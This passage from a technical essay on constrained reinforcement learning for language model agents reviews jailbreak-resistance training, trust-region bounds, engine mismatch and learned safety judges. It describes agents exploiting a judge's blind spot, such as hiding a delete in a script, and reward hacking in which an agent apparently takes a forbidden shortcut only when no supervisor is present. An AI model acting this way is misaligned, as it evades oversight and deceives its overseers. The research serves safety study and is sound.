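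In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. According to the paper's theorem, the defender's reply at such an equilibrium is safe for every possible prompt, including prompts that never came up in training.

The proof assumes that an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one, including a refusal, scores at least 0. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the two strategies could not have been an equilibrium. The scoring rule above meets these conditions, up to scale, only if h is larger than r. If h and r were equal, a harmful reply to a harmless request would score 0, the same as a refusal.

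This promise covers even the worst prompt, whereas a budget covers only the average. However, the proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, and language models usually sample their replies at random. Suppose the best possible score on prompt A is 0, for refusing, while on prompt B a helpful answer scores +1 and a harmful one −1. The attacker always sends A, and the defender always refuses it. If sent B, the defender would give each answer half the time, averaging 0. This is an equilibrium because the attacker gains nothing by switching to B and the defender gains nothing by changing its replies to a prompt it never receives, yet half its replies to B would be harmful. For random replies, the argument therefore guarantees only a non-negative average score on each prompt.

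The proof also depends on refusal being safe. This assumption is reasonable in a chat but can be false for an agent, as with the car that crashes when its guardrail blocks every command. In the workspace, a runner that stops halfway through moving files might leave them damaged. The game therefore needs a safe fallback, just as the filter does.

### Why training may stop short of equilibrium

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. Players who keep adapting to each other may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, two players who always choose the move that beats the opponent's last one will keep cycling through the three moves.

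Self-RedTeam stopped training after 200 steps, with the defender's replies harmless in nearly 100% of its games. This result applies only to the current attacker, which may have missed a better attack. Confirming an equilibrium would require showing that no possible prompt does better, and there are far too many prompts to search.

Many other attacks still worked in tests. The table shows the percentage that succeeded before and after training. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of adversarial prompts, PAIR and AutoDAN automatically refine a single prompt, and X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns.

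| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Every rate fell, but none came close to zero. The first three tests use single prompts, as the theorem does, so the attacks that still succeeded there show that the trained defenders had evidently not reached the equilibrium it describes. The multi-turn attacks, which the game didn't include, succeeded most often.

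Results were much better on plain harmful requests. On one benchmark, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The model also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked suspicious, answering 93.6% of them, down from 98.4%.

Training against a changing attacker made the model more resistant to attack than training on fixed attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on fixed attacks, with the same additional data to preserve its conversational ability, 50.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. The tests with PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming used different judges from the one in training, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to satisfy its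 own judge.

The theorem, then, describes a model that nobody has shown to exist. In her talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Natasha Jaques (2025), one of the project's senior researchers, claims only that the game is "at least pointing us in the right direction" towards a provably safe model. The comparison with fixed attacks supports that claim, but it doesn't show how far the game still is from producing such a model.

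### Two models that cooperate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, also train two language models together, but as partners. In their method, WaltzRL, a conversation agent drafts a reply and a feedback agent judges whether the draft is unsafe or an unnecessary refusal. If the feedback agent finds a problem, it suggests a change, and the conversation agent revises the draft.

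The conversation agent earns 1 for a reply that is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. If the feedback agent judged the first draft correctly, it earns the change in that score, which is +1 for turning a bad reply into a good one and −1 for spoiling a good one. The −1 should be rare, because a draft that the feedback agent judges satisfactory goes out unchanged.

Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, WaltzRL reduced the average success rate of attacks on three benchmarks from 26.5% to 3.7%. Unnecessary refusals on two other benchmarks fell from 25.7% to 7.6%. Training only the conversation agent with the same reward gave an attack success rate of 12.2% and an unnecessary refusal rate of 8.6%. Adding Llama Guard to that model reduced successful attacks to 5.3% but raised unnecessary refusals to 14.9%, because the filter could only block replies, not improve them. On general requests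 unrelated to safety, the feedback agent intervened only 6.7% of the time.

The tests of WaltzRL and Self-RedTeam aren't directly comparable, although WaltzRL's gains look larger. Before either kind of training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 67.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests and 39.0% in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests. Self-RedTeam lowered the first rate to 21.4%, and WaltzRL lowered the second to 4.6%.

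WaltzRL has no safety theorem. Its training prompts come from fixed collections, and no opponent searches for the prompt on which its two models do worst. The models could settle into a poor equilibrium, as in Li and Azizan's framework, and they could share a blind spot because both start from the same model.

WaltzRL keeps both its conversation agent and its feedback agent in use after training, so a successful attack has to get past both, whereas Self-RedTeam uses its attacker only during training. But the feedback agent has less power than a run-time filter that can replace an action, because the conversation agent can ignore its advice. The feedback agent also judged only about 70% of replies correctly on WildJailbreak. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying language models also use careful testing, monitoring and, where necessary, additional guardrails.

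## What open-ended text actions do to the assumptions

Four of MACPO's conditions would matter even for a single agent: the algorithm uses exact advantages, it limits the largest KL divergence in any state, it discounts later costs, and the agent observes the full state. How well a language model agent meets these conditions depends partly on whether one action is a token or a turn.

### Tokens and turns

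An episode in the workspace can be divided into 10,000 tokens or 20 turns. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, then chooses one. A 500-token turn has up to 100,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁵⁰⁰, possible versions. Software can calculate the probability of any particular turn, but it can't go through all the turns the agent might have written instead.

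The choice also affects how precisely a critic can locate the risk. Suppose the runner is about to write the path in a delete command, gets it wrong 2% of the time, and is certain to cause a violation when it does. An accurate token-level critic would give a cost advantage of 0.98 to the token that makes the path wrong and about zero to the tokens after it. A turn-level critic gives one number to the whole message, including the reasoning. The token-level signal is more precise but harder to learn, because the critic has to trace each rare cost back to an earlier token.

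### Small changes add up

The KL divergence between the old and new policies over a whole episode is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the histories that the old policy produces:

KL(episode) = Σ E[ KL(token t) ].

The environment adds nothing to this sum, because it responds to a given command the same way whichever policy produced it. Grouping the tokens into turns doesn't change the sum either.

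Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a limit on how much the probability of any event can change, including a violation:

change in probability ≤ √( KL(episode) / 2 ).

Suppose an update moves the policy by 0.0001 nats per token. Over 10,000 tokens, the total is 1 nat, so the probability of a violation could change by up to √0.5, or about 0.71, compared with a budget of 0.05. To keep the change within 0.01, the total would have to stay below 0.0002 nats, or 0.00000002 nats per token. The worst case is higher because the workspace budget limits the expected number of violations, and an episode of 20 turns could contain 20 of them.

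Developers allow much more drift than this. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept training on mathematics problems stable by excluding every response whose average divergence was above 0.001 nats per token. A 10,000-token episode at that threshold has a divergence of 10 nats. Pinsker's formula then gives a value above 1, so it sets no limit.

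The formula has one advantage over MACPO's theorem, which is that it doesn't need a limit on the largest divergence in any state. Developers can't check that limit for open-ended text or infer it from the average divergence.

Pinsker's inequality uses only the average divergence between the old and new policies. If a history occurs once in 1,000 episodes, making a violation certain there adds at most 0.001 to the overall probability of a violation. The new policy could reach that history more often, but only if its earlier token probabilities also changed, and the total divergence includes those changes. A limit on divergence over the whole episode can therefore replace the limit on the worst state, but policy updates must then be extremely small.

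### The error margin without discounting

Pinsker's inequality cannot show that a policy already at its budget will stay within it, because the inequality allows the cost to rise as well as fall. The trust-region bound could in principle show this if the surrogate cost falls by more than the safety margin.

MACPO's original margin is infinite without discounting, but discounting each token makes little sense for an agent because later harms would count for less. With γ = 0.99, a deletion at the end of the first turn would count as less than 1% of a violation. For a deletion at the end of the episode to keep half its weight, γ would have to be about 0.99993, and the margin's coefficient would then exceed 800 million.

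*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for undiscounted episodes of at most T actions. This version uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Li and colleagues derive the same formula in a few steps. Let u be the largest total variation between the old and new policies for a single action, and let the total cost of an episode lie between 0 and 1.

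- Before action t, the histories that the two policies produce differ by at most (t − 1)u in total variation, because each earlier action adds at most u.
- At any one history, switching to the new policy changes the expected advantage by at most 2u.
- The error at action t comes from averaging this change over the old policy's histories instead of the new policy's, so it is at most 2 × 2u × (t − 1)u.
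- Adding up the errors for all T actions gives 2T(T − 1)u².

By Pinsker's inequality, u² is at most δ/2, where δ is the largest KL divergence for a single action. The margin is therefore at most T(T − 1)δ. This bound grows with the square of the horizon because each action adds error and changes the histories for all later actions.

Li and colleagues also derive tighter margins. For one of these, they apply Pinsker's inequality to the whole history before each action, so the difference between histories grows with the square root of t, and the margin is about (4/3)T^1.5 δ. The table gives both margins for the workspace, with a cost of 1 for any episode that contains a violation.

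| | Tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per episode | 10,000 | 20 |
| KL divergence per action (nats) | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence per episode (nats) | 1 | 1 |
| Pinsker limit on the change in violation probability | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Margin T(T − 1)δ | 9,999 | 19 |
| Margin of about (4/3)T^1.5 δ | 133 | 5.7 |

Counting turns instead of tokens divides the first margin by about 500, the number of tokens in a turn, but every margin in the table is still far above 1, the largest possible change in a probability. The turn-level surrogate is also noisier because it weights each turn by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If every token in a turn becomes 1% more likely, that ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

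For responses of 4,096 tokens and a limit of 0.0001 nats per token, the best margin that Li and colleagues calculate is 4.1, compared with 1,677 for the older formula. A margin of 4.1 is still four times the largest possible change, although they describe their guarantee as non-vacuous. To reach it, they also assume that the old and new distributions over whole responses differ by only 0.05 in total variation. That assumption alone limits the change in the probability of a violation to 0.05, which is much more informative for a safety budget than the margin.

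In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose CPPO, which sets stricter limits for early tokens than for late ones because a change at token t can affect the T − t tokens after it. CPPO also caps the average divergence of everything written so far. If that cap is half the limit for a single token, the margin is half as large but still grows with the square of the horizon.

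CPPO improved accuracy on mathematics, but its looser limits on late tokens could be risky in the workspace, where agents tend to clean up last. The theory permits these limits because the surrogate already includes the direct effect of those tokens. This is reassuring only if the surrogate estimates the cost accurately.

### What the agent observes and what the critic knows

The runner does not fully observe the state if "state" means the actual contents of the computer. If the state is instead the history of everything the agent has read and written, the condition holds, because the probability of each reply depends only on that history and the next command.

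This works only while the mix of workspaces stays the same. Suppose the build directory contains someone's only copy of a file in 2% of the training workspaces, and nothing in the history reveals which ones. Deleting the directory then has a risk of 0.02. If the agent is deployed where the share is 20%, the risk rises to 0.20, even though the policy has not changed and its KL divergence is zero. The guarantee covers the average over the training workspaces, so it does not bound the risk in any particular workspace.

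Treating the history as the state also means that almost no state occurs twice. A critic therefore has to estimate advantages by generalising from other histories, which violates the condition that the algorithm knows the advantages exactly. Qi and colleagues note that critics for language models are expensive to train and often noisy.

Their version of the bound offers a way to do without one. Applied to costs, its surrogate is

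E[ C × Σ (ρ_t − 1) ],

where C is the total cost of an episode, ρ_t is the new probability of token t divided by the old one, and the average is over episodes from the old policy. Developers can calculate this from recorded episodes. The unknown error of a critic becomes ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

The estimation error shrinks slowly when violations are rare. Just measuring a violation rate of about 0.05 to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 episodes, or 18 million tokens.

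### When one character matters

A robot that pushes slightly harder usually gets a slightly different result, but a small change to a command can have a completely different effect. With the workspace as the current directory, `rm -r ./build` deletes a directory inside the workspace, while `rm -r /build`, which is one character shorter, deletes a directory at the top level of the disk. Conversely, `rm -r build`, `find build -delete` and a short Python script can all have the same effect.

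The trust-region proofs work with probabilities and allow any bounded cost function, so they don't assume that similar actions have similar consequences. But for text, KL divergence is a poor indicator of danger.

Suppose an update reverses the runner's preference between two harmless wordings, from 90:10 to 10:90. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats, and the violation rate doesn't change. Suppose another update raises the probability of a destructive command from 0.0001 to 0.01 in each turn. The divergence is only 0.0095 nats per turn, yet the expected number of violations over 20 turns rises from 0.002 to 0.20. For a robot whose movements follow a normal distribution with fixed variance, the divergence grows with the square of the shift in the average movement, so a small divergence at least means the movements are similar.

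The same problem affects methods for limiting policy updates. Qi and colleagues criticise PPO's clipping because the ratio it limits doesn't reflect how much probability an update moves. Standard clipping allows an update that lowers a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81. It discourages one that raises a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, even though the first update moves about 19 times as much probability.

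DPPO estimates how far the whole distribution has moved and blocks updates that would push it further beyond a set limit. It learned faster and more stably than GRPO in experiments that were mostly on mathematics. However, if a rare token begins a destructive path, even a small change in its probability matters. A limit of 0.1 on total variation would allow that change, so DPPO could be less safe even though it learns better.

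One response is to measure similarity inside the model instead of in the text. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) treat each token as an action in a CMDP but place the constraints on the model's internal activations. Their method learns linear limits from examples labelled safe or unsafe. If the activations cross a limit while the model is writing, the method looks for the smallest change that brings them back within it.

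On three language models, this reduced the success of adversarial attacks while preserving the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Activations may therefore reflect the meaning of a text better than its spelling does. But the experiments tested harmful requests to chat models, where the harm is mostly in the text itself. Whether deleting `/build` is harmful also depends on what the directory contains.

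### What happens to cautious critics

Conservative Safety Critics raise the estimated risk of actions that the current policy favours and lower it for actions in the recorded data. The critic therefore rates unfamiliar movements as riskier, but it can rate unfamiliar commands as safer.

Suppose the data contain thousands of harmless uses of `rm -r ./build`, and the policy starts to write `rm -r /build`. The critic's network is likely to represent the two commands almost identically, so updates that raise the estimate for the dangerous command and lower it for the harmless one nearly cancel out. If the estimate is a weighted sum of features, and the two commands have feature vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98, a training step that pushes equally on both estimates raises the dangerous command's estimate by only 2% as much as it would if the vectors were orthogonal.

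A harmless new wording such as `find build -delete` looks less familiar and gets a much larger increase, so the critic is more cautious about this paraphrase than about a dangerous near-copy. More training on actual failures could train the critic to distinguish the two paths, but only after the agent has made that mistake often enough.

Drawing another action when the critic rejects the first one creates a different problem. Suppose 95% of the runner's draft turns contain some version of a destructive command. The critic rejects 90% of those versions and accepts every safe turn. If its mistakes vary with the wording, each new draft is another chance to find a version that it misses. The first turn it accepts is destructive with probability

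(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.66.

Replacing the first rejected draft with a harmless command would reduce this probability to 0.095, because the critic would check only one draft. In robot control, a critic that correctly rejects one movement will probably reject similar ones, so repeated draws are less likely to produce an unsafe movement that it accepts. Drawing 100 movements also takes little computation, whereas 100 drafts of a 500-token turn require 50,000 tokens.

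A token-level critic could reject the slash that starts a wrong path and redraw only that token. This takes less computation, but the critic has to detect the danger before the command is complete. The redrawn token might begin `../`, which leads out of the workspace by another route.

### Two engines, two policies

The proofs also assume that the policy that produced the data is the one the algorithm updates. In language model training, this is often only approximately true. An inference engine, software designed to generate text quickly, produces the agent's turns. A separate training engine then recalculates each token's probability and updates the model.

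Both engines use the same parameters, but they round numbers differently. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) attributes the differences to numerical precision, the low-level programs that do the calculations, and the order in which those programs add numbers. The two engines therefore assign different probabilities to the same token before any learning takes place.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. When a 30-billion-parameter model was trained with an ordinary inference engine, the training reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, whereas with VeXact it rose to 0.753. Most differences between the ordinary engine's probabilities and the training engine's were tiny, but a few tokens were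 nearly three times as likely under one engine as under the other.

The usual monitoring can miss this. In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the estimated KL divergence stayed nearly flat. The estimate compared the new policy with the training engine's version of the old policy, so it did not measure the difference between the engines.

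Qi and colleagues found that training collapsed when they measured the trust region from this recalculated policy, but measuring it from the policy that had generated the text kept training stable. They traced the instability to at most 0.5% of updates, which sharply lowered the probability of a token in an unsuccessful response.

The differences are largest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A small rounding error can change which sub-networks the model uses. According to Li and colleagues, a token can then have a probability of 0.9 in one engine and 0.001 in the other.

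Weighting each token's update by the ratio of its two probabilities corrects the mismatch in theory, but Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a few enormous ratios make this correction very noisy. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, exact weighting raised their bound on the update's squared error to more than 20 times its value without weighting.

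They cap the ratio instead, with a lower cap for tokens the model is confident about. In their tests on three models, this gave better average accuracy than other corrections. The cap reduces noise but introduces some bias, so the surrogate cost is no longer exactly right even with unlimited data.

A more basic remedy is to remove the mismatch. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to BF16, a common number format in which the next value after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 uses the same amount of memory, but its next value after 1 is about 1.0010. Switching to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable. They also point out that corrections during training leave a deployment gap, because training optimises the training engine's policy but users receive the inference engine's.

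The gap matters for safety because the budget applies to the deployed policy. Keeping the KL divergence at 0.00000002 nats per token would require a relative difference of only about 0.02% between the two engines' token probabilities, but a single BF16 rounding step near 1 is about 0.8%. A mismatch of 0.000001 nats per token would add up to 0.01 nats per episode, and Pinsker's inequality would then allow the violation probability to change by up to 0.07, more than the whole budget.

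Unlike the other problems, this one has an engineering solution. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports zero divergence between two widely used engines after making both add numbers in the same order, regardless of how many processors share the work. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) aims for the same result by unifying how the two engines run the model. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a partial remedy for mixture-of-experts models, which is to record the sub-networks the inference engine chose and use the same ones in training. Exact agreement usually makes the engines slower, so developers have to decide how much speed to give up for it.

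### How much drift is there in practice?

Supporters of constrained training can reply that all these limits describe the worst case. Pinsker's inequality allows a change of 0.71 because all the shifted probability could go to violations. Most updates probably change the agent's reasoning and choice of words much more than its file deletions. The earlier rewording had a divergence of 1.76 nats but did not affect safety. MACPO's robots also learned to stay within their budgets with updates far too large for the theorem.

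This argument is reasonable, but it replaces a proof with a claim about how language models usually change. The trust-region experiments described above don't settle whether that claim is true, because they measured rewards rather than violations, mostly on mathematics.

Developers could test this directly by saving the policy before and after an update and running both versions in disposable copies of the workspace. They could calculate the divergence per episode from the inference engine's recorded probabilities and compare the actual change in violations with √(KL/2). If the change stayed below a hundredth of that limit over many updates, that would be evidence that larger steps are safe in similar workspaces. The largest changes would matter more than the average, because a single bad update can exceed the budget.

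Such a test needs about 3,650 episodes for each policy, or 73 million tokens for the pair, to measure a change in a violation rate near 0.05 to within 0.01. A developer could run it at occasional checkpoints but probably not after every update.

A check that takes less work would use recorded histories that end just before a delete command. Developers could calculate how likely the old and new policies are to continue with `/build` or another known destructive path. They could then detect a rise in that probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 without waiting for an accident. The check would miss destructive commands that nobody had listed, so it could show that an update is dangerous but not that it is safe.

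## Whether a safety cost can be learned from text

The guarantees for constrained training assume the cost is given. For robots this is usually reasonable, because a few lines of code can check whether a robot is too close to a wall. A program can also count the files that the workspace agents delete outside their directory. But it can't check whether an email revealed a secret, or whether the user would have agreed to a deletion. Developers get such judgments from a trained classifier (like the cost model in *Safe RLHF*), a language model acting as a judge, or limits learned from labelled examples.

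Let C be the number of real violations in an episode and Ĉ the number that the judge reports. Then

E[C] = E[Ĉ] + E[missed violations] − E[false alarms].

Constrained training can control only E[Ĉ], the expected value of the judge's cost estimate. Even if training keeps E[Ĉ] within the budget d at every update, the actual number of violations can exceed d by up to the number the judge misses.

### A language model as the judge

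Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) train chat models to take back harmful text while they are still writing, in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. The model first writes a token for the type of violation, then one that makes the surrounding software remove the last X tokens from what the user sees. It then continues from the safe part.

A second language model, called a safety critic, reads each response and marks any violation. A response with no violation and no retraction earns +1, and one with an uncorrected violation earns −1. A justified retraction earns +1 if the final text is safe and useful and −0.2 if it isn't. An unnecessary retraction earns −0.5. GRPO uses these scores to train the model that writes the responses. This critic judges existing text and doesn't predict future costs, so it supplies the cost signal that a safety critic in the usual sense would learn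 from.

Sel and colleagues tested the critic on 100 prompt–response pairs that they wrote, and had it judge each pair three times. Its accuracy was between 97.6% and 98.0%, depending on its instructions. All 100 pairs seem to be violations, because the counts by severity (43 high, 38 medium and 19 low) add up to 100. If so, the test measures how many violations the critic catches but not how often it wrongly flags a safe response. The set is also small, so if the critic missed two pairs, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

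After this training, attacks on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, succeeded 1% to 2% of the time, down from 24% to 28%. When the researchers stopped one model from retracting text, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, so much of the protection came from the retractions. An agent can't take back a command that has already run, so the workspace software would have to hold each command until the turn was complete. Even then, the method would help only if the model recognised the danger from the text alone.

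### Costs from written rules

Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, derive costs from rules in ordinary language. Their method, SMALL, starts with a language model that shortens the rule to one sentence. Hand-written software describes each agent's surroundings in words, and an encoder turns the rule and the description into vectors. A small language model also decides whether the agent is breaking the rule, with v = 1 for yes and v = 0 for no. The predicted cost is

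ĉ = v × max(0, relevance),

where relevance increases with the similarity between the two vectors. A multi-agent version of PPO then trains the agents with a Lagrange multiplier and a critic for the predicted cost.

In one test, two simulated four-legged robots had to reach their targets without touching hazards or each other. Agents trained without a cost had an average reward of 12.5 and a violation cost of 22.4. SMALL reduced the cost to 5.8 and the reward to 11.6. Replacing the rule's vector with random numbers raised the cost to 34.5, which suggests the meaning of the rule mattered.

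Without the yes-or-no decision, similarity alone set the cost, and the agents became so cautious that their reward fell to 5.1, with a cost of 4.8. The paper also reports a run without the model that makes this decision, with a reward of 12.5 and a cost of 10.8, but doesn't make clear how the two runs differ.

Wang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. None of the agents they compared with SMALL had a cost signal, so the results don't show how close SMALL comes to training with the true cost. Its predicted cost also differs from the number of violations. If a typical violation has a relevance of 0.6, a budget of 0.05 on the predicted cost allows about 0.083 real violations per episode.

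### Limits inside the model

In SaP, the method that Chen and colleagues use to keep a language model's activations within learned limits, each limit has the form

w · f ≤ ξ,

where f is a vector of features calculated from the activations, and w and ξ are learned. Together, the limits enclose a region called a polytope. Each safe or unsafe label in the training data stands for a judgment about whether the expected future cost from a text is within budget, so the polytope acts as a safety critic with a yes-or-no output.

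The idea builds on a theorem about learning constraints from safe behaviour. If the cost is a linear function of the features, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. For example, an equal mixture of two policies with expected costs of 0.02 and 0.04 has an expected cost of 0.03. A set of known safe policies therefore defines a region that is certain to be safe. But calculating that region is infeasible with thousands of features, so SaP learns the boundary as a classifier would. This means it can classify unsafe text as safe.

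Although the training labels contained no categories of harm, one of SaP's limits responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. With Llama2-7B, SaP reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.3%.

An ordinary neural network classified held-out texts for the same model more accurately (97.3% against 91.2%), but it gave a weaker defence when Chen and colleagues used it to adjust activations. One likely reason is that the adjustment searches for the nearest activations the classifier accepts, which may be ones it accepts by mistake. A high score on a fixed test set doesn't show how well a classifier performs when an algorithm searches for outputs that it accepts.

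### What a 98% judge reports

Suppose 1% of episodes contain a violation, and a judge correctly labels 98% of episodes with a violation and 98% of clean ones. Of 10,000 episodes, 100 contain a violation, and the judge flags 98 of them. It also wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 clean episodes. The reported violation rate is 296 in 10,000, or about 3%, and only about a third of the flagged episodes contain a violation.

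In general, if p is the true rate, s the share of violations that the judge catches and q the share of clean episodes that it passes,

reported rate = s p + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With this judge, even an agent that never caused harm would have a reported violation rate of 2%. If the developers set a budget of 1% on reported violations, the multiplier would keep rising, as it does with a zero budget. Such an agent could reduce its penalty only by avoiding whatever triggers false alarms, perhaps by never deleting anything.

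Developers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them. To allow a true violation rate of 1%, they would set the budget for reported violations at 2.96%. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes in the assumed error rates. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 1.5% instead of the assumed 2%, the same budget allows a true violation rate of 1.5%.

The problem is worse when the judge checks every turn. If the workspace agents were exactly on their budget, the judge would report about 0.05 real violations and 0.40 false ones per episode, nine times the budget in total. People could discard the false alarms, but they would have to read about nine alarms for each real violation and would still not see the violations the judge missed.

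### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

Random mistakes do limited damage. If a judge is wrong 18% of the time regardless of the text, a violation has an expected cost of 0.82 and a clean action has an expected cost of 0.18, so training still favours the clean action. This may be why Sel and colleagues got good results from a weaker critic that was 82% accurate. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded 2% to 4% of the time on LMSYS, not much more often than with the stronger critic.

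Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to repeat whatever the judge misses. In the clean-up example, the sweeping delete has an expected reward of 0.90 and the targeted one 0.70. If the runner can also put the sweeping delete inside a Python script, where the judge never detects the violation, the policy can learn to use the script.

As in the earlier calculation with a KL penalty, training subtracts twice the risk from the reward, but now it uses the reported risk. With β = 0.05, the best policy changes as follows:

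| Method | Share before | Real risk | Reported risk | Score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted delete | 90% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 70% |
| Sweeping command | 9.68% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | under 0.01% |
| Sweeping script | 0.32% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 30% |

Before training, the judge catches 98% of violations. During training, the reported violation rate falls from 0.047 to 0.014, while the real rate rises from 0.048 to about 0.10, twice the budget. By the end, the judge catches only about 13% of violations. With a weaker KL penalty of β = 0.02, the runner would use the script almost every time.

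The judge's accuracy fell because the policy's behaviour shifted towards cases the judge got wrong, even though the judge didn't change and no one attacked it. Accuracy measured before the policy is trained is therefore a poor guide to the judge's accuracy afterwards.

Developers can look for this by having people check a random sample of the episodes that the judge passed. In this example, a sample of 50 would include at least one missed violation more than 99% of the time. Violations that the judge rarely misses are much harder to find. If people find no violations in a sample of 300, the developers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of passed episodes contain one.

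### Agents that settle on an exploit

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) shows how small language models behave in training when the signal leaves out part of what matters. It converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test environments from 2017, into text. In some of them, the agent trains on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and were trained with GRPO.

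In the Boat Race environment, the agent is meant to complete laps of a small track. It earns a reward for crossing an arrow in the right direction, so it can collect rewards by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Models of every size learned to do this. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22, while the hidden reward ended near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

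Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid goes straight to the nearest reward. GRPO then reinforces that route because it scores higher than the other attempts in the group, and the model never samples the better route. Neither more detailed credit for individual steps nor a longer history helped. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

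Another environment, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut through a forbidden square. The hidden reward always includes a penalty for crossing that square, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), the supervisor is present in half the episodes and the penalty is 30. The shortcut scores 47 without the penalty and 17 with it, while the safe route scores 41.

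Çağatan and Zhao say that their agents settled on the shortcut before discovering the safe route, but the scores of their largest model suggest a different explanation. An agent that always took the shortcut would average 32 on the observed reward and 17 on the hidden one. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 and 25, although its training had not fully converged. If the scoring was the same as in Gallego's version, these figures fit an agent that usually takes the safe route when the supervisor is present and the shortcut when it is absent. A judge that reads only some episodes could teach an agent the same distinction if the agent can tell which episodes the judge reads.

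These experiments show what happens when agents are trained on a reward that omits some harm. They don't show that constrained training fails, because none of the agents had a separate cost or a multiplier. Results were mixed where the observed and hidden rewards were the same. In Distributional Shift, which changes the position of obstacles, training worked well at every model size. In Island Navigation, the smaller models learned to walk into the water and drown, which ended the episode quickly and avoided the penalty for each further step.

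### Rules from one-bit warnings

Gallego tested whether a language model could learn about danger from much less data than a critic needs. His method, EPO-Safe, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model plans its actions in a few episodes and receives one bit per step indicating whether the action was dangerous. It then writes or revises a short list of rules, which goes into its prompt for the next round of episodes.

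The model found safe behaviour within one or two rounds (5 to 15 episodes). In a task with a movable box, it learned that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous but from the west was safe. By the last round, the median number of warnings was zero in all five gridworlds with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in four of the five with Gemini 3 Flash. The method also worked in text versions of office tasks such as migrating a database.

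A median of zero warnings did not always come with the best result. In Absent Supervisor, Claude's hidden reward ranged from 17 to 41 over three runs, with a median of 25. When Gallego removed the warnings and let the model reflect on reward alone, it used the reflection to justify unsafe shortcuts. In Boat Race, Claude's median hidden reward was −10 with this reward-only reflection, compared with 20 without any reflection.

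Safety critics are limited by a shortage of failures to learn from, and these results offer a way around it. A general-purpose model has already learned a lot about the world, so a few warnings can be enough for it to infer a rule that covers many actions. People can also read and correct the rules.

But the warnings came from the hidden reward itself, so they never missed a danger, and Gallego tested only false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, performance fell by 15% on average and by 59% in Absent Supervisor. Repetition helps the model discard false alarms. At that rate, a harmless step repeated in three episodes has a one in eight chance of triggering a warning each time, whereas a dangerous step always triggers one. Repetition can't reveal a danger that the signal always misses, and Gallego expects missed dangers to be the more serious problem.

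### Safe behaviour on unfamiliar tasks

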